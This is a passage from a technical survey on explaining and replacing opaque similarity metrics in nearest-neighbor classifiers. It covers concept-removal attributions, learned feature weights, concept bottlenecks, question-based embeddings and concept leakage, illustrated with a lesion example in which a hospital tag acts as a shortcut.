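The arithmetic is exact, but as with ProtoPNet's boxes, a cell's embedding can depend on the rest of the image. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, used the same property of averages to locate image classifiers' evidence for each class. For Swin and MaxViT, two networks that pass information between distant patches, at least one background cell showed evidence of the object's class in about 90% of photographs. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 36% and 38%, so most of the evidence in the background had come from the object. For ResNet-50, which processes images more locally, covering the object made less difference (34.5%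 before and 28.7% after).

A map that links two patches of bare skin could thus reflect the lesions beside them. Opitz and colleagues likewise warn that comparing word embeddings from a network's last layer can be deceptive, because each embedding also contains information from the surrounding words.

### Removing a concept from the embedding

The methods so far point to places in the image. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, try to find out what the network sees there. They train a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few items in a fixed list. Each item is a direction in the embedding space, which they call a concept. If $a_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $v_k$ is concept $k$, and $u_{i,k}$ is the concept's strength in that image, then removing the concept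 gives

$$a_i / c_k = a_i - u_{i,k} \, v_k$$

The importance of the concept for images $i$ and $j$ is the drop in the similarity $f$ when the program removes it from one image, plus the drop when it removes it from the other:

$$e^k(a_i, a_j) = \bigl(f(a_i, a_j) - f(a_i/c_k, a_j)\bigr) + \bigl(f(a_i, a_j) - f(a_i, a_j/c_k)\bigr)$$

If the lesion score and the tag are the two concepts, removing the tag from either the query or case A lowers their dot product by 9. The tag's importance is the sum of these two drops, 18. The lesion score's importance is 0.18. The total, 18.18, is twice the dot product. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always holds for dot products if the concepts reconstruct the embeddings perfectly.

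They tested the method on six image networks, including DINOv2, SigLIP and ResNet-50. To know which concepts were present, they made collages of four small pictures, each showing a different kind of object. When they removed a shared concept from one collage of a pair, cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of pairs. They then tried to predict the similarity of 3,000 pairs from the importances of 1,500 concepts. The average $R^2$ was 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. Of three other kinds of explanation, the best was the product of the concept strengths, which reached 0.88 and 0.85.

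This test is easier to pass than it looks. By the theorem, the dot product equals half the sum of the importances when reconstruction is perfect, so a high $R^2$ for cosine similarity, which is a rescaled dot product, is unsurprising. It shows that the explanation leaves out little of the score, but not that each concept's share is correct or that people can tell what the concept means.

The result also depends on the number of concepts. With 2,000 concepts, $R^2$ fell to −14.8 for cosine similarity and −230 for Euclidean distance. The prediction formula had to learn 2,000 weights from 2,400 pairs, so it probably overfitted, and these scores reflect the test more than the quality of the explanations.

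The concepts have no names at first. Roberts and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of clothing and looked at the image patches where each concept was strongest. They called concept 1184 "stripes" because its top patches showed stripes. Such a name needs checking, for example against striped shirts where the concept is weak and plain shirts where it is strong. Madsen and colleagues made the same point with their "sports" variable, which also encoded gender.

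Concepts can also overlap. In one pair of collages, only the first contained a truck, yet removing the truck concept from it lowered the similarity between the two. The second collage contained a car, and Roberts and colleagues think trucks and cars share features such as wheels and windows. They limited that experiment to ten concepts and expect a longer list to separate the features better, but say the right length is hard to choose. They also acknowledge that some features may not correspond to single directions in the embedding.

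### Does an explanation that adds up have to be right?

Several of these methods guarantee that their parts add up to the score, at least under certain conditions. But the parts would also add up if a program credited the lesion and the tag with 4.545 each. The table compares the different ways the methods divide the score for the query and case A under the (1, 3) scaling. For Euclidean distance, the score is minus the distance, so a higher score still means more similar.

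| Method | Lesion | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| BiLRP, or Integrated Jacobians with a blank reference (dot product) | 0.09 | 9 |
| Integrated Jacobians with a tagged reference (dot product) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Concept removal (dot product) | 0.18 | 18 |
| Concept removal (cosine similarity) | −0.02 | 1.61 |
| Concept removal (Euclidean distance) | −0.60 | 4.61 |

Four of the five rows attribute the match mainly to the tag. They disagree about the lesion, which counts slightly toward similarity with the dot product and against it with the other two measures. Both answers are defensible because a harmless-looking lesion and a suspicious one score differently on the feature, but both have some of it. This example has only two features and a network simple enough to read. In a deep network, the methods can disagree far more, and nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

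Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each one as a separate piece of evidence. They mention that studies using different methods have all suggested that text embeddings don't account enough for negation. Such agreement is some evidence, though methods with similar assumptions can make the same mistake.

A more direct test is to change the feature named in the explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues added logos to photographs of trucks, and CLIP's classifier made the expected errors. However, the result can depend on which images are changed. If we erase the tag from the lesion query only, its cosine similarity to A falls from 0.97 to 0.29. If we erase it from both images, the similarity rises to 1, because two embeddings with only a lesion score point in the same direction. Someone who tried only the second change might wrongly conclude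 that the tag had made the images less similar.

Maps of matching regions, like ProtoPNet's matches, show which parts of an image affected the similarity score but not what the network responded to in them. If two tissue slides match because they came from the same scanner, a map would have no specific region to mark. Concept methods suit these cases better, if one of the concepts captures the scanner and someone recognizes it.

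The maps are also large. Eberle and colleagues grouped pixels into 8 × 8 blocks, which gives 256 blocks in a 128 × 128 image and 65,536 pairs of blocks for every neighbor. A readable display has to leave out nearly all of them. Soria and colleagues found the same problem in prototype networks, where guaranteeing a label often took thousands of pairs.

### Why this case and not another

A neighbor's rank depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other stored cases. An explanation of one score can therefore be accurate and still give the wrong reason for the retrieval. Suppose every photograph in a database has the same dark border, which adds 20 to every score, while the lesions add between 1 and 5. The border would account for 20 of the top neighbor's 25 points, but it would have no effect on the ranking, which would depend entirely on the lesions.

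Roberts and colleagues ran into something similar with the clothing photographs. The contrast between garment and background seemed to be one of the most important concepts for the similarity of two striped garments. They note that many images share such concepts and suggest giving a concept less weight the more widespread it is.

For a dot product, there is a simple remedy, which is to explain the difference between two scores:

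$$z \cdot z_i - z \cdot z_j = z \cdot (z_i - z_j)$$

The most informative comparison for a vote is between the scores of the last case that made the list and the first that didn't. Anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels out. In the lesion example, ranking by dot product under the (1, 3) scaling gives the neighbors A, B and C, with E next. C scores 8.17 and E 0.92. The tag accounts for 7.2 of the 7.25 difference and the lesion for 0.05, so the tag kept E, the benign case, off the list.

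Roberts and colleagues also average the importances over groups of images. For a query showing a striped long-sleeved shirt, the network scored a group of printed T-shirts as dissimilar, and the main concepts behind the difference were striped long sleeves and a central print. A dermatologist could use a group explanation to ask why the benign cases ranked low. But an average may hide an unusual reason for leaving out one important case, and someone still has to decide which cases to put in the group.

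### Do these explanations help people?

There is little evidence from human participants. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested their explanations on 41 people, most of whom had a background in data science, engineering or business analytics. Each participant saw ten pairs of sentences, with three explanations per pair, and guessed whether the language model had rated the pair as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar.

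Besides the matrix of word pairs, the study tested explanations by analogy, which show other pairs of sentences with a similar relationship. For the harp and the keyboard, one analogy was "A guy is playing hackysack" and "A man is playing a keyboard", with a distance of 0.40. Participants guessed significantly better with the analogies or the full matrix than with any of the three alternatives. The analogies did slightly, but not significantly, better than the matrix. Some participants preferred the analogies because they gave more information, while others preferred the word-based explanations because they were brief.

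However, participants could have guessed correctly without understanding the reasons. The analogies came with the model's distances, so a person could see three values near 0.4 and answer "somewhat similar". The word-based explanations came with the fitted formula's predicted distance. Ramamurthy and colleagues reply that participants didn't know how accurate these numbers were and had to judge whether the reasons made sense, and they give further evidence that people used their own judgment with the analogies. The study had no group without explanations, and it used sentences, which people can compare more easily than tissue slides.

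Roberts and colleagues call for more user studies of similarity explanations. The forward simulation test with edited inputs would suit such studies well if one group saw only the neighbors and another also saw which features accounted for the scores. If the second group predicted the classifier's outputs no better, the explanations would not have given readers a usable understanding of the metric, even if the feature contributions summed exactly to the score.

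## Can similarity be built from features people can name?

Rudin advises replacing black boxes rather than explaining them, and researchers can do the same with an opaque metric by using one that people can read. If a program compared lesions only by diameter, border and color, each with a known weight, the weighted differences would fully explain the ranking, and the critics' objection would no longer apply.

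How far this works depends on where the named features come from. A table of laboratory results already contains them, but a program, usually a neural network, has to estimate them from a photograph.

### Learned weights on readable features

The simplest replacement keeps the features as they are and learns how much each should count. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2021), in *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, write the weighted distance as

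$$d_\Lambda(x, x_i) = (x - x_i)^{\top} \Lambda \, (x - x_i)$$

where $\Lambda$ is a table of weights. Ramamurthy and colleagues fitted the same formula to an existing metric, but here it serves as the metric. Researchers call its square root a Mahalanobis distance. If only the diagonal of $\Lambda$ contains weights, each feature has a single weight, as in Nosofsky's distance. Other entries multiply the difference in one feature by the difference in another, which makes the table harder to read.

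Large-margin nearest neighbors is a method for learning $\Lambda$ from labeled cases. It looks for intruders, which are neighbors with the wrong label, and adjusts the weights until the intruders are clearly farther away than the cases with the right label. In a simplified form, it solves

$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{i} d_\Lambda(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\Lambda(x_i, x_l) \ge d_\Lambda(x_i, x_j) + 1$$

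where $x_j$ is the nearest case with the same label as $x_i$, and $x_l$ is any case with a different label.

Applied to the five stored lesions with diagonal weights, the method learns to ignore the lesion score and rely on the hospital tag. The strictest requirement comes from C and E, the closest pair with different diagnoses, and it is $0.24\,w_{\text{lesion}} + 0.63\,w_{\text{tag}} \ge 1$. The optimal solution gives the lesion score a weight of 0 and the hospital tag a weight of 1.59, because the tags separate the two diagnoses more cleanly. The harmless-looking query is then classified as malignant, 3 votes to 0. But a dermatologist who saw those two weights would reject the metric without looking at any neighbors. She could also repair it by giving all the weight to the lesion score. The nearest cases would then be D, E and C, and the vote would be benign, 2 to 1.

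Göpfert and colleagues go further and give every stored case its own diagonal weights, so that one patient's record can be compared mainly by age and another's by blood pressure. Training raises a case's weights on the features where that case agrees with nearby cases of its own class. They compared the methods on 14 datasets with $k = 5$. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of them.

| Dataset | Plain distance | One set of learned weights | Weights for each stored case |
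|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal tumors | 82 | 81 | 88 |
| Breast cancer | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Robot navigation | 79 | 80 | 83 |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere | 77 | 79 | 90 |

Individual weights did better than plain distance on 13 of the 14 datasets and one point worse on breast cancer, a difference within the normal variation between test runs. Readability therefore did not hurt performance here, although nobody compared the results with a deep embedding. The reader does have more to look at, since the five neighbors for one query about an adrenal tumor come with 160 weights, 32 each.

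The weights are only as easy to interpret as the features they apply to. Three of the datasets contain handwritten digits, and in at least two of those the features are pixels. A high weight on one pixel shows which part of the image the program relied on, but not what pattern it detected there.

### Neighbors in a space of predicted concepts

For images, the program first has to estimate the named features. A concept bottleneck model does this before it computes a label. The one in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), for example, scores a knee X-ray for concepts such as bone spurs and then predicts the severity of arthritis. A retrieval classifier could use these scores as its embedding and let the nearest cases vote. A doctor could then see that a neighbor ranked high because both knees had bone spurs.

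The concept scores can come from a network trained on images that people annotated concept by concept. *Clarity* (2026) calls this annotation a very strenuous process and says people often disagree about whether a concept is present. Getting the scores from a network like CLIP takes less work. The score for "bone spurs" is then the similarity between the embeddings of the X-ray and the words, which is the kind of opaque score the concepts were supposed to replace. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a printed logo, so its score for "striped shirt" could also respond to lettering on the shirt.

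For text, the features can be answers to yes-or-no questions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) asks a language model each question and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. This works only if the model answers correctly, and it takes one call to the model per question. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million texts would cost $244,551 even with a cheap model.

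They therefore used the language model mainly to write the questions. Their program sorts a large collection of texts into clusters and has the model write questions whose answer is yes only for the texts in one cluster. For example, "Does it live in water?" is too broad to separate whales and dolphins from sharks and giraffes, but a question about echolocation works. A small network then learns to predict the answers, which reduces the cost to about $41.

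The table compares the result with ordinary embeddings, on scales where 100 is perfect. The columns give the correlation with human similarity ratings, the agreement between automatic clusters and the true categories, and the quality of the top ten search results.

| Method | Similarity ratings | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedding | 82.3 | 43.1 | 62.1 |
| Sentence-BERT, newer version | 80.0 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
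| Yes-or-no answers | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | – | – | 48.0 |

Sun and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to that of many advanced black-box models. That is fair for the similarity ratings, but in search, the task closest to a neighbor vote, the answers scored less than half as high as OpenAI's embedding and well below a keyword formula from the 1990s, which is also readable.

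The explanations are also long. If two texts have $n$ and $n_i$ yes answers and share $b$ of them, their cosine similarity is $b/\sqrt{n\,n_i}$. The reader can list the $b$ shared answers, which account for the score exactly. But an average pair of texts shared 449 yes answers, and each counts equally, so no single answer accounts for much of the score.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the list by arranging the questions in levels, from general to specific. The program computes similarity from specific questions but shows the reader the general ones above them. It performed only slightly worse with 3,462 questions than with 13,914. The shorter list is easier to read, but it doesn't show exactly what the program compared. In one example, the program replaced "Is the information provided related to health or medical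 conditions?" with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which is a different question.

The answers are also less reliable than they look, because in both systems the small network predicts them from an ordinary black-box embedding. In Sun and colleagues' system, it agreed with the language model 96% of the time. At that rate, a text with 10,000 questions would have about 400 wrong answers, nearly as many as the 449 an average pair of texts shares. In Oda and colleagues' example, the network answered yes when asked whether the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" was likely to be used in academic coursework.

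Oda and colleagues also found that performance peaked when the program counted an answer as yes at a probability of about 0.3 or higher. The metric therefore worked best when many of its "yes" answers had a probability below 0.5. The researchers warn that a low threshold can widen the gap between what the model counts as yes and what a person would, and they call for more human evaluation.

### Sparse codes and fuzzy rules

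Instead of choosing concepts beforehand, researchers can extract them from an existing embedding. The sparse autoencoders that removed concepts from embeddings in the last section can also supply a new metric. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, call theirs CSIM. If $u$ and $u'$ list the strengths of the concepts in two images, and $w$ holds weights chosen by the user, the score is

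$$\text{CSIM}_w = \frac{(u \odot w) \cdot (u' \odot w)}{\lVert u \odot w \rVert \, \lVert u' \odot w \rVert}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. With all weights at 1, this is the cosine similarity of the concept strengths.

They tested it on photographs of clothing. A flipped photograph had a similarity of 0.995 to the original, and a plain white image had a similarity of 0.069. These results are sensible, though they had chosen the number of concepts to do well on this test. But similarity also stayed high when they removed all color (0.997) or inverted the colors (0.956), which they attribute to the embeddings. A metric this insensitive to color would be useless to a dermatologist who needs to compare the colors of moles, and the dermatologist could not tell from the names of the concepts that color was missing.

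The weights had the intended effect in most cases. Striped and plain garments had an average similarity of 0.55. Ignoring the relevant concepts raised this to 0.72, and counting only those concepts lowered it to 0.40. For V-necks and crew necks, ignoring the neckline raised the score only from 0.63 to 0.64. Roberts and colleagues suspect that other features, such as patterns, dominated those comparisons. They don't report the accuracy of a vote based on CSIM or its agreement with people, but they plan a user study.

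Some evidence suggests that sparse codes preserve similarity. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) found that they matched human ratings of words about as well as the dense embeddings they came from. The names given to the units are less well supported. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names each unit after the concept whose CLIP scores it follows most closely, so the labels for one opaque network come from another. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a better check, which compares the units with human annotations and then tests whether they respond correctly to two images that differ in exactly one concept.

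Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, put similarity into words. Their program divides an endoscopy image into 196 patches, embeds each with a finished network, and measures how close it is to prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue. It converts each closeness $s$ into "low", "medium" or "high" with a degree of fit $\mu$. The evidence for class $c$, with prototypes $P_c$, is

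$$E^c = \frac{1}{|P_c|} \sum_{p \in P_c} s_p \, \mu_p$$

The program labels a patch abnormal if the abnormal evidence is greater than the normal evidence, and the patches then vote on the image. Under a typical rule, a patch is abnormal if its similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high and its similarity to normal prototype 1 is low. One collection of images produced 35 such rules, none with more than six conditions.

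When the network had trained on endoscopy images, the rules did nearly as well as a linear classifier on the same embeddings. On images from a swallowed camera, they had a 0.80 chance of ranking an abnormal image above a normal one, compared with 0.83 for the linear classifier and 0.79 for a vote of the nearest prototypes. On another collection, with a network that had trained on everyday photographs, the rules scored 0.93, the linear classifier 0.96 and the prototype vote 0.84.

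But "high similarity to prototype 6" still means closeness in the embedding space of an unexplained network. The doctor sees a patch of real tissue beside the rule and has to guess which features the similarity reflects, as with ProtoPNet. The rules are also incomplete, because each shows only the strongest conditions while the evidence averages over all the prototypes. This is why raising the number of prototypes per class from 5 to 15 improved the score from 0.78 to 0.85 without lengthening the rules. Clinicians have not yet tested the rules.

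### Dimensions learned from people's choices

The odd-one-out choices used to measure agreement with people can also supply the features. In 2020 Hebart and colleagues used 1.46 million of these choices to give each object in THINGS a short list of non-negative numbers. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. Training maximizes the probability of people's choices while a penalty pushes most numbers to zero, so each object has only a few large ones.

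This produced 49 dimensions, which people could name, for example as "animal-related", "food-related" or "made of metal", by looking at the objects that scored highest on each. The dimensions predicted 64.6% of individual choices, about 92% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. SigLIP's ordinary embedding got only about a third of the way, though the comparison favors the dimensions because training fitted them directly to these objects.

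This similarity comes from people's choices, so there is no network to explain. The dimension names are still only summaries. An object's value for "animal-related" is computed from those choices, and it may also reflect something that animals in the collection tend to share, such as fur or an outdoor setting. The method also gives no values for a new photograph, so someone would have to collect more choices or train a network to predict the dimensions, and that network would be opaque.

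In 2025 Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the same method to the choices implied by a network's embeddings. The network's dimensions also looked easy to name, but they mostly reflected visual properties, whereas the human dimensions mostly reflected meaning. Dimensions with similar names can therefore sort the same objects differently. The 49 dimensions for everyday objects also would not help a pathologist, who would need dimensions built from other pathologists' choices.

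### Letting the user say which similarity matters

Since people compare the same images in different respects, a fixed list of weights will sometimes be wrong even if every feature has a clear name. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built tools that let pathologists adjust a search for similar tissue images from past patients. A pathologist can select the region that matters, pick results that are good examples, or move a slider for a concept such as fused glands. The slider shifts the query's embedding $z$ along a direction $v_c$ that stands for the concept:

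$$z' = z + a\,v_c$$

The program then searches again from $z'$. Pathologists preferred these tools to an ordinary search page and found the retrieved images more useful, and their diagnoses were no less accurate. They also trusted the program more, which would be a drawback if the metric relied on a shortcut. More usefully, some used the tools to test how the program worked and to tell its errors from their own.

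The user controls only a few directions of the embedding, and nobody can interpret the metric as a whole. In the lesion example, a slider for the hospital tag would solve the problem. Moving the query from (0.1, 3.0) to (0.1, 0) makes D, E and C the nearest cases and changes the vote to benign. But a designer would include that slider only after suspecting that the tag affected the vote. With a slider for the lesion score instead, the tag would still affect the distances.

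### Scores that carry more than their names

The main objection to concept spaces is that a network still predicts the concepts, and its scores can contain information that the concept names don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a network scores "irregular border" from 0 to 1, and lesions with regular borders get 0.14 if they come from one hospital and 0.10 if they come from another. A dermatologist would read both scores as "regular". But a query scored 0.14 is at distance 0 from the regular lesions of its own hospital and 0.04 from those of the other, so the hospital determines which of these lesions rank nearest, even though the score is labeled "irregular border".

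Training can encourage this. *Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a joint procedure that in essence minimizes

$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the final label and $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$. If $\lambda$ is small, the network can improve the final label by putting other useful information into the concept scores. Training the concepts first and the label afterwards removes this incentive, but a score can still differ between hospitals by accident. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that such scores do encode more than their concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully work.

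Rounding every score to yes or no fixes the border example, since both lesions become "no", but it doesn't work if there are many questions. Suppose a network is asked 1,000 questions that have nothing to do with the hospital, and wrongly answers yes 12% of the time for images from one hospital and 8% for images from the other. A single answer reveals almost nothing about which hospital an image came from. But an image from the first hospital gets about 120 yes answers and one from the second about 80, give or take 10. If the errors were independent, the count alone would identify the hospital about 98% of the time.

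Experimenters could measure leakage by training a classifier to identify the hospital from the concept scores, as de Jong and colleagues did with embeddings. The classifier could have some success even without leakage, because hospitals treat different patients. A second classifier, trained on concept labels assigned by people, would provide a baseline. If the classifier using the network's scores does much better than this baseline, that would suggest leakage.

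Advocates of concept spaces have a good reply to the more general complaint that a network is still involved. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, says that people may not understand how a network gets from an image to a concept but may be able to verify by eye that the concept is there. A dermatologist can look at a lesion and disagree with "irregular border", but she can't check a similarity score of 0.83. Moving the opaque step is therefore an improvement if a reader can check the result. The dermatologist can only check whether the lesion fits the name, though, and would not notice the difference between concept scores of 0.10 and 0.14.

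### When the names are enough

Replacing a learned embedding with named features works best for tabular data, where features such as age or blood pressure already have a meaning and a value, without a network. Anyone can read the weight on each feature, and learning these weights usually improved accuracy in tests by Göpfert and colleagues. The replacement can also work for images in a field with a settled vocabulary, if experts agree on when each term applies and have labeled enough images to test the predictions.

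Some resemblances don't fit any list of features. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, point out that people see a likeness between the Earth and a peach, which share few visible attributes, because the crust, mantle and core correspond to the skin, flesh and pit. Roberts and colleagues also concede that their concepts may miss abstract or relational similarities. Adding more concepts may recover some of these, but it also lengthens the explanation and makes leakage harder to detect.

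Describing images in words avoids the need for a fixed list of features. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) treats two images as more similar when it takes a longer description to tell them apart. It reports that this measure matches human ratings better than CLIP does on one image-similarity benchmark. A reader can check the descriptions, but a program still has to judge how well each one fits an image.

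CLIP scores, sparse codes and rules over prototypes only move the opaque step from the ranking to the features. A dermatologist could remove it by scoring the border, color and diameter of each lesion herself and using the program only to search for neighbors. Every step would then be readable, but she would have to score every stored case as well as the query, which is the work the network was supposed to save her.
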